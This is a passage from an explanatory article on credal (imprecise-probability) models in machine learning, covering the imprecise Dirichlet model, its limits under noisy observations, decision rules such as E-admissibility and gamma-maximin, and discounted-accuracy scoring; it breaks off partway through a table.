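# Credal and imprecise probabilistic models in machine learning

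## What a set of probabilities adds to a prediction

A credal model is a machine learning model that predicts with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. An ordinary weather model might give rain a probability of 0.3, while a credal model might give it a range from 0.2 to 0.5, with a wider range when there is less evidence. The idea comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which philosophers and statisticians developed long before neural networks were common. The usual references are Isaac Levi's writings of the 1970s and Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea because a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

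### Two ways to arrive at one half

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, can give probability 1/2 to each of two classes for different reasons. In one case, it predicts the toss of a coin, and its training data contain thousands of tosses of the same coin, about half of them heads. In another, the input is unlike anything in the training data, which favour neither class. The outputs are identical, but another thousand tosses would leave the first probability at about 1/2, while a few hundred labelled examples similar to the unfamiliar input might move the second to 0.95 or 0.05.

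The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even if the true distribution were known. The uncertainty about the unfamiliar input is epistemic, which means it comes from not knowing the true distribution and more information can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may find the two answers equally likely, as with a coin, but can find the right one in a dictionary.

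The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added. The apparent randomness then disappears, but the larger model is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Once the inputs, classes and family of models are fixed, though, the distinction is clear enough to work with.

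Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the difference between the unfamiliar input and the coin may not affect what a system should do if it has to answer at once, a point Bayesians often make. The difference does matter when the system can refuse, wait or collect more data, because more data helps with the unfamiliar input but not with the coin. The problem is worse in real networks than in this example, because their output on a hard input is often far from 1/2. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show several confident failures, including one photograph that the network EfficientNet mislabelled "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and another that it mislabelled "stone wall" with 88%.

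### Credal sets and their bounds

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, all treated as compatible with what is known. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability that the event does not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

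A coin known to be fair has the single probability 0.5 for heads, while a coin about which nothing is known has the whole interval from 0 to 1. A credal set that contains every distribution is called vacuous, and it gives every uncertain event the bounds 0 and 1.

The lowest and highest probabilities of an event always occur at the set's extreme points, so finding these bounds does not require searching the whole set. The extreme points are the members that are not mixtures of other members. When the set has corners, they are the corners. The bounds occur there because a mixture gives an event a probability between those that its components give it.

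Take a wildlife camera and three networks, each of which assigns probabilities to the same blurred photograph:

| | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Wolf or fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Network 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Network 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lower probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Upper probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last column shows that bounds do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. Every network gives wolf and fox a combined probability between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas adding their separate bounds would give a range from 0.2 to 0.8. The added range is wider because no network gives both classes their lowest probability, or both their highest.

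Many methods keep only a lower and an upper bound for each class. These probability intervals define their own credal set, which contains every distribution that respects all the bounds. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the lower probability of a group of classes under such a set. It is the larger of two numbers: the sum of the lower bounds inside the group, and one minus the sum of the upper bounds outside it. For wolf or fox, these are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the lower probability is 0.4, as in the table.

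The intervals lose some information. The mixtures of the three networks form a triangle, whereas the intervals define a hexagon that contains the triangle and has three further corners that no network produced. One of those corners gives dog 0.4, wolf 0.2 and fox 0.4, a tie between dog and fox, although dog is more probable than fox by at least 0.1 everywhere in the triangle. With four classes, the intervals can also loosen the bounds on the combined probability of two classes. If one network outputs (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and another (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), both give the first two classes a combined probability of exactly 0.5, yet the intervals alone allow anything from 0 to 1.

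### Four forms of output

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a Python package for uncertainty methods, brings together four ways of reporting a prediction: a single distribution, a distribution over distributions, a credal set and a set of labels. The examples of the coin and the unfamiliar input show what information each one keeps.

An ordinary neural network outputs a single probability distribution, which ranks the classes and shows how random the outcome appears to be, but not how much evidence supports the estimate. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that acting on such an estimate means treating it as the truth.

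A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over probability distributions. For the coin it has a narrow peak at 1/2, and for the unfamiliar input it may spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. A Bayesian neural network produces one by using Bayes' rule to combine a prior distribution over the network's parameters with the training data, which gives a posterior distribution. Each setting of the parameters yields one prediction, so uncertainty about the parameters becomes uncertainty about the prediction. The exact calculation is feasible only for the simplest networks, so in practice one draws a few parameter settings from an approximate posterior (Wang and colleagues use ten) and averages their predictions.

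A deep ensemble produces a similar output more directly, by averaging the predictions of several networks, often five, trained separately and usually from different random starts. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, but computationally demanding. Some researchers regard them as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, and the two methods differ little at prediction time, since both produce a short list of equally weighted distributions.

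Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a learner who considers every bias of a coin equally probable with one who is certain that the coin is fair. After averaging over the possible biases, both give heads a probability of 1/2. A user can therefore tell the two cases apart only by looking at the spread of the second-order distribution before taking the average.

A credal set can start from the same short list, but it keeps the bounds without the weights. The coin might get an interval of 0.49 to 0.51, and the unfamiliar input one of 0.05 to 0.9. According to *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), randomness within each member captures aleatoric uncertainty and the size of the set captures epistemic uncertainty, although researchers disagree about how to measure that size. A credal set has no ranking of its members, so a distribution at the edge has the same standing as one in the middle.

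A set of labels lists the classes that remain plausible. Conformal prediction, a method that works on top of any classifier, produces label sets that contain the true class at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. This guarantee is useful, but the coin and the unfamiliar input may both receive the set of both classes, which gives no probabilities and doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. The source is clear only under special assumptions. If the input fully determines the outcome and the training data contain no errors, a second label can only reflect ignorance.

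### The dispute over weights

Supporters of credal sets argue that a distribution over models needs a weight for every model, and that someone who is ignorant has no basis for choosing those weights. The usual answer, weighting all possibilities equally, gives different results depending on how the possibilities are described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a cube whose side is somewhere between 1 and 2. Equal weighting of the side gives probability 1/2 to a side below 1.5, which is the same event as a volume below 3.375. Equal weighting of the volume, which runs from 1 to 8, gives that event a probability of about 0.34. Someone who knows nothing about the side beyond its range knows nothing more about the volume either, so at least one of these probabilities reflects information the person doesn't have. The set of all distributions avoids the problem because it is the same under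 either description.

In neural networks the difficulty is practical. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) repeats a common criticism of Bayesian methods, that the choice of prior strongly influences both the prediction and its stated uncertainty. In a deep ensemble of five networks, each has a weight of 1/5 only because five were trained.

Bayesians reply that weights carry information that a set discards. If 99 of 100 networks give a class probability 0.9 and one gives it 0.2, the average is 0.893, but the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9, as it would if the networks had split evenly. Because the interval comes from a minimum and a maximum, training more networks can widen it but cannot narrow it. *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence* (2013) argues that a second-order method generally gives more precise results because it can take into account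 the relative precision of each piece of evidence.

Some Bayesians go further and argue that even a second-order distribution is unnecessary. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), which belongs to a debate of the 1980s, holds that the model behind a probability already contains the information about how accurate that probability is. This information shows in how much the probability changes with new evidence. If every bias of a coin is equally probable at first, a single head moves the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. After a hundred tosses with fifty heads, the probability is again 1/2, but more is known about the coin, so one more head moves it only to 0.505.

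Updating a credal set on new evidence can also turn a precise probability into an uninformative one. Gelman (2006), in *The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip*, presents this as a paradox. A fair coin has probability 1/2 of heads, and the chance that a champion boxer beats a champion wrestler can be anything from 0 to 1. A reliable witness then reports only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Under each distribution in the set, the probability of heads becomes equal to the boxer's prior chance of winning, so the interval for heads widens from the single value 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If a set is vacuous, so that the prior probability of a hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence leaves that range unchanged. Usable methods therefore start from a nearly vacuous set, as the imprecise Dirichlet model does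 for learning from counts.

The value of the weights in a second-order distribution depends on how they are used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a decision-maker who averages the distribution and acts on the result behaves just like one who started with a single distribution. A decision-maker who lets the spread influence the decision departs from orthodox Bayesian theory about as far as a supporter of sets of probabilities does. Most machine learning systems that abstain when their models disagree use the spread in this way, whatever their designers call them. For these systems, I think the philosophical argument no longer settles which representation to use, and the choice depends on which works better.

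### Three tests and one question

Researchers cannot observe the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so they judge an estimate by how useful it is. In selective prediction, the system leaves the most uncertain cases unanswered, and researchers plot its accuracy on the rest as the share of unanswered cases grows. The curve rises if the uncertainty score is good and stays flat if the unanswered cases are chosen at random. Errors on inputs with inherently random outcomes count as much as errors on unfamiliar inputs, so a score can do well by detecting either kind of uncertainty.

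Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses an uncertainty score to distinguish inputs that resemble the training data from inputs of another kind. Wang and colleagues train networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then mix in pictures of house numbers at test time. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ordinary one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two ordinary inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.9, the OOD input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. This test is closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty, since a noisy input of a familiar kind should score low.

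Under distribution shift, the data change but the task and the classes stay the same. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five Dutch medical centres, provides a realistic example. Wang and colleagues train on images from three centres that use one make of scanner and test on images from two centres that use other makes. Shift is a problem for every method that estimates uncertainty from past data. Thousands of tosses justify a narrow interval for a coin's probability of heads, but the interval stays just as narrow if someone swaps the coin. A credal set protects against shift only if its construction allows for the change.

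It is hard to tell whether credal sets do better on these three tests than Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles, because most comparisons use different trained networks, and the better score may simply come from the more accurate one. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by building both representations from the same list of predictions, once with equal weights and once as probability intervals. Any remaining gap comes from the representation or from the formula that turns it into a score.

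## Learning from counts with a set of priors

Counts are the simplest data for learning a credal set. Walley (1996) introduced the standard method, the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM), with the example of a bag of coloured marbles whose contents are unknown, including which colours it holds. Suppose that six draws with replacement give three blue, two green and one red. The problem is to find the probability that the next marble is red.

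### A prior as imaginary draws

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the unknown shares θ_j of the colours j in the bag. The usual choice for counts is a Dirichlet distribution, which has a positive strength s and a proportion t_j for each colour, with the proportions adding up to 1. Its density is proportional to the product of the terms θ_j^(s t_j − 1). The probability of the observed counts n_j is proportional to the product of the terms θ_j^(n_j). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution with n_j + s t_j in place of s t_j.

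Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes these parameters as counters. The prior acts like s imaginary draws, of which s t_j had colour j, and the real draws are added on top. After N real draws, the probability that the next marble has colour j is

(n_j + s t_j) / (N + s).

This is a weighted average of the prior proportion t_j and the observed frequency n_j/N, with weights s and N.

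Statisticians have proposed several Dirichlet priors to express ignorance. Most give every class the same proportion, but they differ in strength. With K classes, Perks's prior has s = 1, Jeffreys's has s = K/2, and the uniform prior of Bayes and Laplace has s = K. Lee recomputes Walley's comparison of such priors for one red marble in six draws:

| Classes | Perks | Jeffreys | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
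| Four, one of them red | 0.179 | 0.188 | 0.200 |
| Red and not red | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| Three, two of them shades of red | 0.238 | 0.267 | 0.333 |

The draws are the same throughout, yet the probability of red ranges from 0.179 to 0.333. Haldane's prior, the limit as s goes to 0, gives the observed frequency of 1/6 in every row. It is weaker in smaller samples, since after a single red marble it gives probability 1 to red on the next draw.

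### Every set of proportions at once

The IDM fixes s but not the proportions. It starts from the set of all Dirichlet priors of strength s and updates each one by Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the standard assumption for sets of probabilities. The predicted probability of colour j rises with t_j, so its bounds come from letting t_j approach 0 and 1:

lower probability = n_j / (N + s), upper probability = (n_j + s) / (N + s).

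At the lower bound, all the imaginary draws had other colours, and at the upper bound, they all had colour j. For one red marble in six draws, s = 2 gives an interval from 1/8 to 3/8, and s = 1 gives one from 1/7 to 2/7. With 100 red marbles in 600 draws, the observed frequency is still 1/6, but the interval for s = 2 shrinks to 100/602 to 102/602, or about 0.166 to 0.169. The width is s/(N + s), so it falls from 1 to 1/2 after s draws.

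Together, the bounds for all the classes define a credal set, and each of its extreme points comes from assigning all the imaginary draws to one class. If the bag could contain only red, green and blue marbles, the six draws and s = 2 would give a triangle with corners (3/8, 2/8, 3/8), (1/8, 4/8, 3/8) and (1/8, 2/8, 5/8). More draws shrink the triangle towards the observed frequencies. Credal classifiers apply the same formulas to the counts in their training data.

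The bounds for red depend only on the count of red marbles, the total and s, so they stay the same however the other colours are divided into classes. This is because merging two classes of a Dirichlet distribution adds their real and imaginary draws and leaves s unchanged. A uniform prior lacks this property, just as equal weighting gave two different answers for the cube of unknown size. Walley requires this independence from the choice of classes because someone who doesn't know what is in the bag has no correct list of colours to start from.

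Bernard connects the IDM to Perks's prior. If we can split red, or everything else, into any number of classes, red's share of the classes can be anything between 0 and 1, and the predictions from Perks's prior then cover exactly the IDM interval for s = 1. With Jeffreys's prior or the uniform prior, the predictions range from 0 to 1 whatever the data, because the strength of those priors grows with the number of classes.

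Before the first draw, the IDM gives every colour probability bounds of 0 and 1. A vacuous set of priors would keep those bounds after any number of draws, but each prior in the IDM has the weight of only s draws, so the observed draws soon outweigh it.

The IDM can learn from counts because its set of priors is vacuous about some quantities but not all, a state Walley calls near-ignorance. The set is vacuous about the probability of each colour on the next draw, but not about the probability that the next two draws give red and then blue. For known proportions, that second probability is the product of the two colours' shares, which is at most 1/4, so complete ignorance would mean an interval from 0 to 1/4. Mangili and Benavoli (2013), in *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex*, give the IDM's upper bound as s/(4(s + 1)), which is 1/6 for s = 2. The priors therefore build in a tendency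 for colours to repeat.

### The choice of s

The data don't determine s. A larger value gives wider intervals and more cautious conclusions. Most arguments for a particular value are based on which established methods' results the intervals should contain.

Bernard's argument for s = 1 comes from significance testing. Suppose that ten trials produce eight successes and two failures, and the hypothesis is that the chance of success is at most 1/2. The p-value depends on whether the experimenter planned to stop after ten trials, eight successes or two failures, and on whether results exactly as extreme as the observed one are counted. The possible p-values run from 11/1024 to 56/1024 (0.011 to 0.055), so some fall below the usual 5% threshold for rejecting the hypothesis and others do not. With s = 1, the IDM's lower and upper probabilities for the hypothesis are exactly these two numbers,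 so they bound all the possible p-values and can be calculated without knowing the experimenter's plan.

The argument for s = 2 is that, with two classes, the intervals also cover the results from the Haldane, Jeffreys and uniform priors. This argument weakens as the number of classes grows. If there are ten possible colours and six draws are all red, the uniform prior gives red a probability of about 0.44, while the IDM with s = 2 gives at least 0.75. Walley suggests either s = 1 or s = 2. With six draws, going from 1 to 2 widens the interval from 0.14 to 0.25, but with 600 draws the choice hardly matters.

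### Observations that can be mistaken

The IDM assumes that every colour is recorded correctly. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, examined what happens without that assumption. In their model, each draw has an unobserved true class and a recorded class that may differ from it. The draws are independent and come from fixed but unknown proportions. The recorded class depends only on the true class of that draw, and the error probabilities are known. The crucial condition is that every true class has some chance, however small, of producing every recorded class.

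They proved that, under these assumptions, the IDM's prediction for the next true class stays vacuous, with bounds of 0 and 1 for every sample, however large. For example, if a medical test gives a wrong result once in a thousand cases, for both the ill and the healthy, the probability that the next person is ill would still have bounds of 0 and 1 after a million results.

The most extreme priors cause this. A person whose prior makes almost every marble in the bag red can explain a blue record in two ways. Either the bag contains blue marbles, or someone misread a red one. Misreading has a fixed positive probability, while the probability of drawing a blue marble goes to 0 as the prior's proportion of red approaches 1. So for any sample, no matter how large or how many of its records are blue, the set contains a prior extreme enough to make misreading the better explanation of every blue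 record. This keeps the upper probability of red at 1, and priors with almost no red keep the lower probability at 0.

When errors are impossible, a single blue marble refutes the idea that all marbles are red, whatever the prior. The probability of the data falls to zero at the extreme proportions, which keeps extreme priors from producing equally extreme estimates. Any positive error rate removes that zero, so the result changes abruptly. In the simplest example given by Piatti and colleagues, there are two classes, s = 2, and both observations belong to the first class. The probability of the first class lies between 0.5 and 1 with no errors, but between 0 and 1 with any positive error rate. Replacing the known error rate with a continuous probability distribution over possible rates doesn't help.

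The upper probability of a class falls below 1 only if the records include an observation that the class could never produce. The lower probability rises above 0 only if they include an observation that no other class could produce. If a medical test never gives a false positive but sometimes misses the disease, one positive result raises the lower probability of illness above 0. The upper probability of illness stays at 1, because all the negative results could be misses.

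Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, showed that the problem affects every near-ignorance set of priors, not only sets of Dirichlet priors. If a quantity has vacuous bounds at the start, and the probability of the data is continuous and positive for all possible proportions, the bounds remain vacuous. This holds for continuous measurements with Gaussian noise as well as for misread classes. With a single ordinary prior, though, a tiny error rate makes only a tiny difference, so statisticians usually ignore it. Piatti and colleagues conclude that one should judge an error rate against the weakness of the prior beliefs, not in absolute terms.

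### Possible remedies

An obvious way to avoid this problem is to predict the recorded class instead of the true one. The most common version treats the records as true and applies the ordinary IDM. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify in theory but acknowledge that it has given useful results in several applications, and they leave this conflict as an open problem. The intervals from this approach cover uncertainty due to sample size but not errors in the records, which matters in machine learning because training labels often contain mistakes.

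Correcting for the errors afterwards can give impossible results. Suppose the error rate is 20% and none of ten records belongs to the first class. The ordinary IDM with s = 2 gives an upper probability of 1/6 that the next record belongs to that class. But errors alone should put at least 20% of records there, so converting 1/6 into a probability for the true class gives a negative number. If the priors include the 20% minimum from the start, the bounds for the next record stay at 20% and 80% whatever the data.

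A better remedy is to exclude the extreme priors by keeping every t_j at least a small distance from 0 and 1. Piatti and colleagues report that learning then resumes. In another example, they plot the prediction over the whole range of t for 12 records of one class, 23 of the other and an error rate of 20%. The upper probability of the first class appears to be about 0.34, and the rise to 1 is visible only when they enlarge the part of the plot where t is above 0.99999.

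A calculation with their formula shows that the exclusion can do little harm. Take two classes, s = 2, an error rate of 1%, and a minimum of one in a million for each t_j. After two records of the first class and none of the second, the lower probability of the first class is only about 0.002, compared with 0.5 if errors were impossible. After four such records it is about 0.60, compared with 0.67. Each further record of the first class makes it much less probable that all the records were misread, so the effect of even a very small minimum soon fades.

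The objection to this remedy is that the model no longer starts out vacuous, and that Piatti and colleagues know of no principle for setting the minimum, though they suggest looking for one. For a practical system, an arbitrary minimum still seems a smaller defect than being unable to learn, particularly since s is also chosen by judgement.

Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011), in *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, found that near-ignorance and imperfect observations are compatible for some other kinds of data. If the unknown quantity can be any real number, such as the mean of a set of noisy measurements, a set of Gaussian priors can start out vacuous about it and still learn. The set includes priors centred arbitrarily far away, but those centred farther away must be wider, so the data can always outweigh them. The IDM's priors for two classes do not allow this,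 because a proportion cannot go beyond 0 or 1 and the extreme priors concentrate at those limits.

### A model without a prior

*Learning from multinomial data* (Coolen and Augustin, 2005) proposes an alternative that uses no prior. It represents the colours as segments of a wheel with a spinning arrow, where each colour occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size. Six draws mark six lines that divide the wheel into six slices, and the next draw is equally likely to land in any of them. Lines of the same colour must be next to each other. The three blue lines therefore enclose two slices that must be blue, and the blue segment may extend into the slices on either side, so the probability of blue lies between 2/6 and 4/6. The single red line encloses no slice, but the red segment may extend into the slices on both sides, so the probability of red lies between 0 and 2/6.

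The IDM's lower probability for red was 1/8 with s = 2 and 1/7 with s = 1. Coolen and Augustin argue that a single red marble is not strong evidence that red will appear again, unless one makes assumptions about how many colours there are. They object that after one draw, the IDM gives the same colour a probability of at least 1/2 with s = 1, or 1/3 with s = 2, of appearing again. With 100 red marbles in 600 draws, the dispute hardly matters, because the wheel gives an interval from 99/600 to 101/600, or about 0.165 to 0.168.

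The two methods also treat unseen colours differently. If six draws produce six different colours, another new colour seems much more likely than if all six are the same. With s = 2, the IDM gives a new colour an upper probability of 1/4 in both cases. The upper probability on the wheel is 1 in the first case and 1/6 in the second.

The trade-off is that the wheel's intervals depend on how the classes are defined. Suppose that three draws produce a yellow, a blue and a white marble, and we want the probability that the next one is red or yellow. If the records list all three colours, the wheel's interval is 0 to 1. If they list the blue and white marbles only as "other", it is 0 to 2/3. The IDM with s = 2 gives 1/5 to 3/5 in both cases. Coolen and Augustin defend the difference by arguing that a more detailed record has less information about each class, but it means that a user can narrow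 an interval just by recording less detail.

Mangili and Benavoli later constructed a near-ignorance set of priors that avoids this dependence. Its bounds are (n_j − s)/N and (n_j + s)/N, cut off at 0 and 1, as if s of the real draws could move from one class to another. With s = 1, the interval for red is 0 to 1/3, the same as with the wheel.

The wheel's main limitation is that it predicts future draws but does not estimate the proportions in the bag. Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that the IDM allows a far wider range of inferences and makes it easier to include prior knowledge. The wheel does not solve the problem of mistaken observations either, because it too assumes that every recorded colour is correct.

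## Choosing and scoring answers under a set of probabilities

An ordinary classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. The distributions in a credal set may rank different classes first, so the system needs a decision rule to choose an answer. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* observes that researchers rarely judge credal sets by the decisions they lead to, and instead use substitutes such as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

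### Four decision rules

Suppose one network gives the classes a, b and c the probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), another gives them (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the credal set contains all mixtures of the two. The probabilities of a and b each range from 0.2 to 0.5 and always add up to 0.7, while the probability of c stays at 0.3. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward for naming a class is its probability.

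Interval dominance drops a class if its upper probability is below the lower probability of some other class. The highest lower probability here is 0.3, for c, and no class has an upper probability below 0.3, so all three classes stay.

Maximality drops a class only if another class credally dominates it, meaning the other class is more probable under every distribution in the set. Here, each class is less probable than each of the others under at least one distribution in the set, so all three stay again.

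E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") keeps a class if it is the most probable, alone or tied, under at least one distribution in the set. Since a and b have a combined probability of 0.7, one of them always has at least 0.35, more than c, so the answer is a or b.

Gamma-maximin chooses the option with the best worst case, which here is the class with the highest lower probability. It picks c, whose lower probability is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for each of the others.

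Interval dominance and maximality differ on the mixtures of the three wildlife networks. Interval dominance keeps fox because fox's upper probability equals dog's lower probability, 0.4. Maximality drops fox because dog is more probable in every mixture. Both rules keep wolf, which ties with dog under the second network.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, proved that every E-admissible option is maximal and that interval dominance never rules out a maximal option. The gamma-maximin choice is always maximal but, like c, may not be E-admissible. Corani and Mignatti (2014) show in *Credal Model Averaging for classification* that interval dominance and maximality agree when there are only two classes, because a class that is always the more probable of two always has more than half the probability. E-admissibility and maximality also agree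 whenever there are only two options.

Interval dominance is the most cautious of these rules, and it takes less computation than maximality. For n classes it needs 2n bounds, whereas maximality can need n² − n comparisons. With 1,000 classes, that is 2,000 bounds versus up to 999,000 comparisons. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick filter before applying a stricter rule. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses it alone. The system commits to an answer if only one candidate survives and otherwise presents all the survivors.

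The amount of computation grows quickly when an input can have several labels at once. Ten possible labels allow 1,024 combinations and more than 500,000 pairs of combinations. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022), in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, found a much faster way to apply maximality when the loss is the number of wrong labels. They regard maximality as a reasonable approximation to E-admissibility, which is usually harder to compute.

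Checking only the members of an ensemble can miss E-admissible classes. Comparing two classes at the extreme points is enough to test whether one dominates the other, but a class can be the most probable in a mixture without being the most probable at any extreme point. If the two networks had given (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), neither would have ranked c first, but their average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), does. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke overlook this in an example. They exclude one of four label combinations because none of four listed distributions ranks it first, although an equal mixture of two of those distributions gives all four combinations a probability of 1/4.

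### When the worst case favours a class that is never best

Gamma-maximin picks c even though c is not the most probable class under any distribution in the set. This happens because the rule scores a under the second network's distribution and b under the first's, although at most one of these distributions can be true.

Tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b gives the correct answer with probability 0.35 under every member of the credal set, compared with 0.3 for c. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that whenever the credal set is closed and an option is not E-admissible, some random choice among the E-admissible options has a higher expected reward under every member. This is an argument against maximality, which keeps c because it compares options only in pairs. Once random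 choices count as options, maximality and E-admissibility agree.

Gamma-maximin would choose the coin toss too if it were available, since its worst case is 0.35. The rule assigns a value of 0.2 to both a and b, but 0.35 to a random choice between them. This violates the independence postulate of expected utility theory, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. Schervish and colleagues add that theories of this kind can produce incoherent recommendations when one decision follows another.

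Troffaes gives an example in which a coin's probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The bets include one that pays 2.35 whatever happens, one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Gamma-maximin chooses the first, although choosing the second with probability 1/5 and the third with probability 4/5 gives an expected payment of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. Gamma-maximin would also choose the first bet if nothing were known about the coin, so its choice doesn't show how much is known. The other rules return fewer options as the credal set shrinks.

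Choosing c can still be justified. If a system must name one class and cannot randomise, 0.3 is the best guarantee it can have. The probability of c is also never more than 0.2 below that of the best class, while a and b can each fall short by 0.3. Troffaes considers gamma-maximin appropriate for someone who cares only about the worst case. Levi's theory instead applies E-admissibility first, which would exclude c, and uses the worst case only to choose among the remaining options. That order seems preferable for most classifiers. When a system can return several classes, gamma-maximin also loses much of the benefit of a credal set, because answering only c hides the uncertainty about whether a or b is more probable.

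### Discounted accuracy

Classifiers are usually scored by accuracy, the share of cases they get right. A score for set-valued predictions has to reward sets that contain the true class without rewarding a system that always predicts every class. Discounted accuracy gives a prediction of k classes a score of 1/k if the true class is among them, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers borrowed this score from another branch of machine learning without giving their own justification for it. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, later derived it from a betting game. A bookmaker accepts bets only on single classes and pays 1 for a correct bet. A bettor who considers k classes possible can pick one at random, with any probabilities, while the bookmaker can assume any class frequencies. If the bettor backs one class less often than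 the others, the true class might always be that one. The safest strategy is therefore to back all k equally often, which wins with probability 1/k whenever the true class is among them. This is the same worst-case reasoning as gamma-maximin, applied to complete ignorance about which of the k classes is true.

Discounted accuracy gives a set of answers the same value as a random guess from it. An ordinary classifier that always picks an answer from the set will therefore outscore the credal classifier if its picks are even slightly better than random. Zaffalon and colleagues concede that discounted accuracy is probably the least favourable of the reasonable ways to evaluate a credal classifier.

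### The two doctors

Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, illustrate the problem with two doctors who must decide whether patients are healthy or ill. One guesses at random, and the other admits ignorance by always answering "healthy or ill". The hospital earns money in proportion to their discounted accuracy. Each doctor earns the hospital 1/2 per visit on average, but the guesser earns it either 0 or 1 each time, while the other always earns it exactly 1/2. A risk-averse manager therefore prefers the second doctor.

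To include this preference in the score, Zaffalon and colleagues apply a concave utility function u to the discounted accuracy x of each prediction. Concave means that each further gain in x adds less utility, which is how economists represent risk aversion. The expected utility is then approximately

u(mean) + ½ u″(mean) × variance,

where u″, the second derivative, is negative. It follows that a credal classifier with the same average discounted accuracy as an ordinary one is preferable under this approximation for any strictly concave utility, provided that some of its set-valued answers contain the true class.

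The two standard utilities give 0 to a wrong answer and 1 to a correct single class. They differ in the value of a correct answer with two classes, for which x = 1/2, and their names refer to that value:

u65(x) = 1.6x − 0.6x², so u65(1/2) = 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65

u80(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x², so u80(1/2) = 1.10 − 0.30 = 0.80.

A footnote in Corani and Antonucci's paper swaps the two formulas. For answers that contain the true class, the scores are:

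| Classes named | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Under u65, the doctor who admits ignorance scores 0.65 on every visit, while the guesser still averages 0.5. Corani and Antonucci support the range from 0.65 to 0.80 by noting that F1, a common score for search engines, always falls between u65 and u80. This shows that the values aren't unusual, but they may still not suit a particular user.

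The argument from risk aversion also depends on how many predictions matter to the same person. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the total at the end of the day. Over many predictions, the guesser's luck averages out. With two classes and a logarithmic utility of the total reward, the advantage of admitting ignorance under their formula is about 0.056 for one prediction and 0.005 for a hundred. Scores on test data apply the utility to each prediction separately, so they reflect the patient's view even when the system's owner is in the trader's position.

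### How the utility can decide the winner

The main objection to these scores is that the choice of utility can determine which method wins. This already happens with the classes a, b and c. The expected scores of the answers are the same under every distribution in the credal set:

| Answer | Rule | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | Gamma-maximin | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
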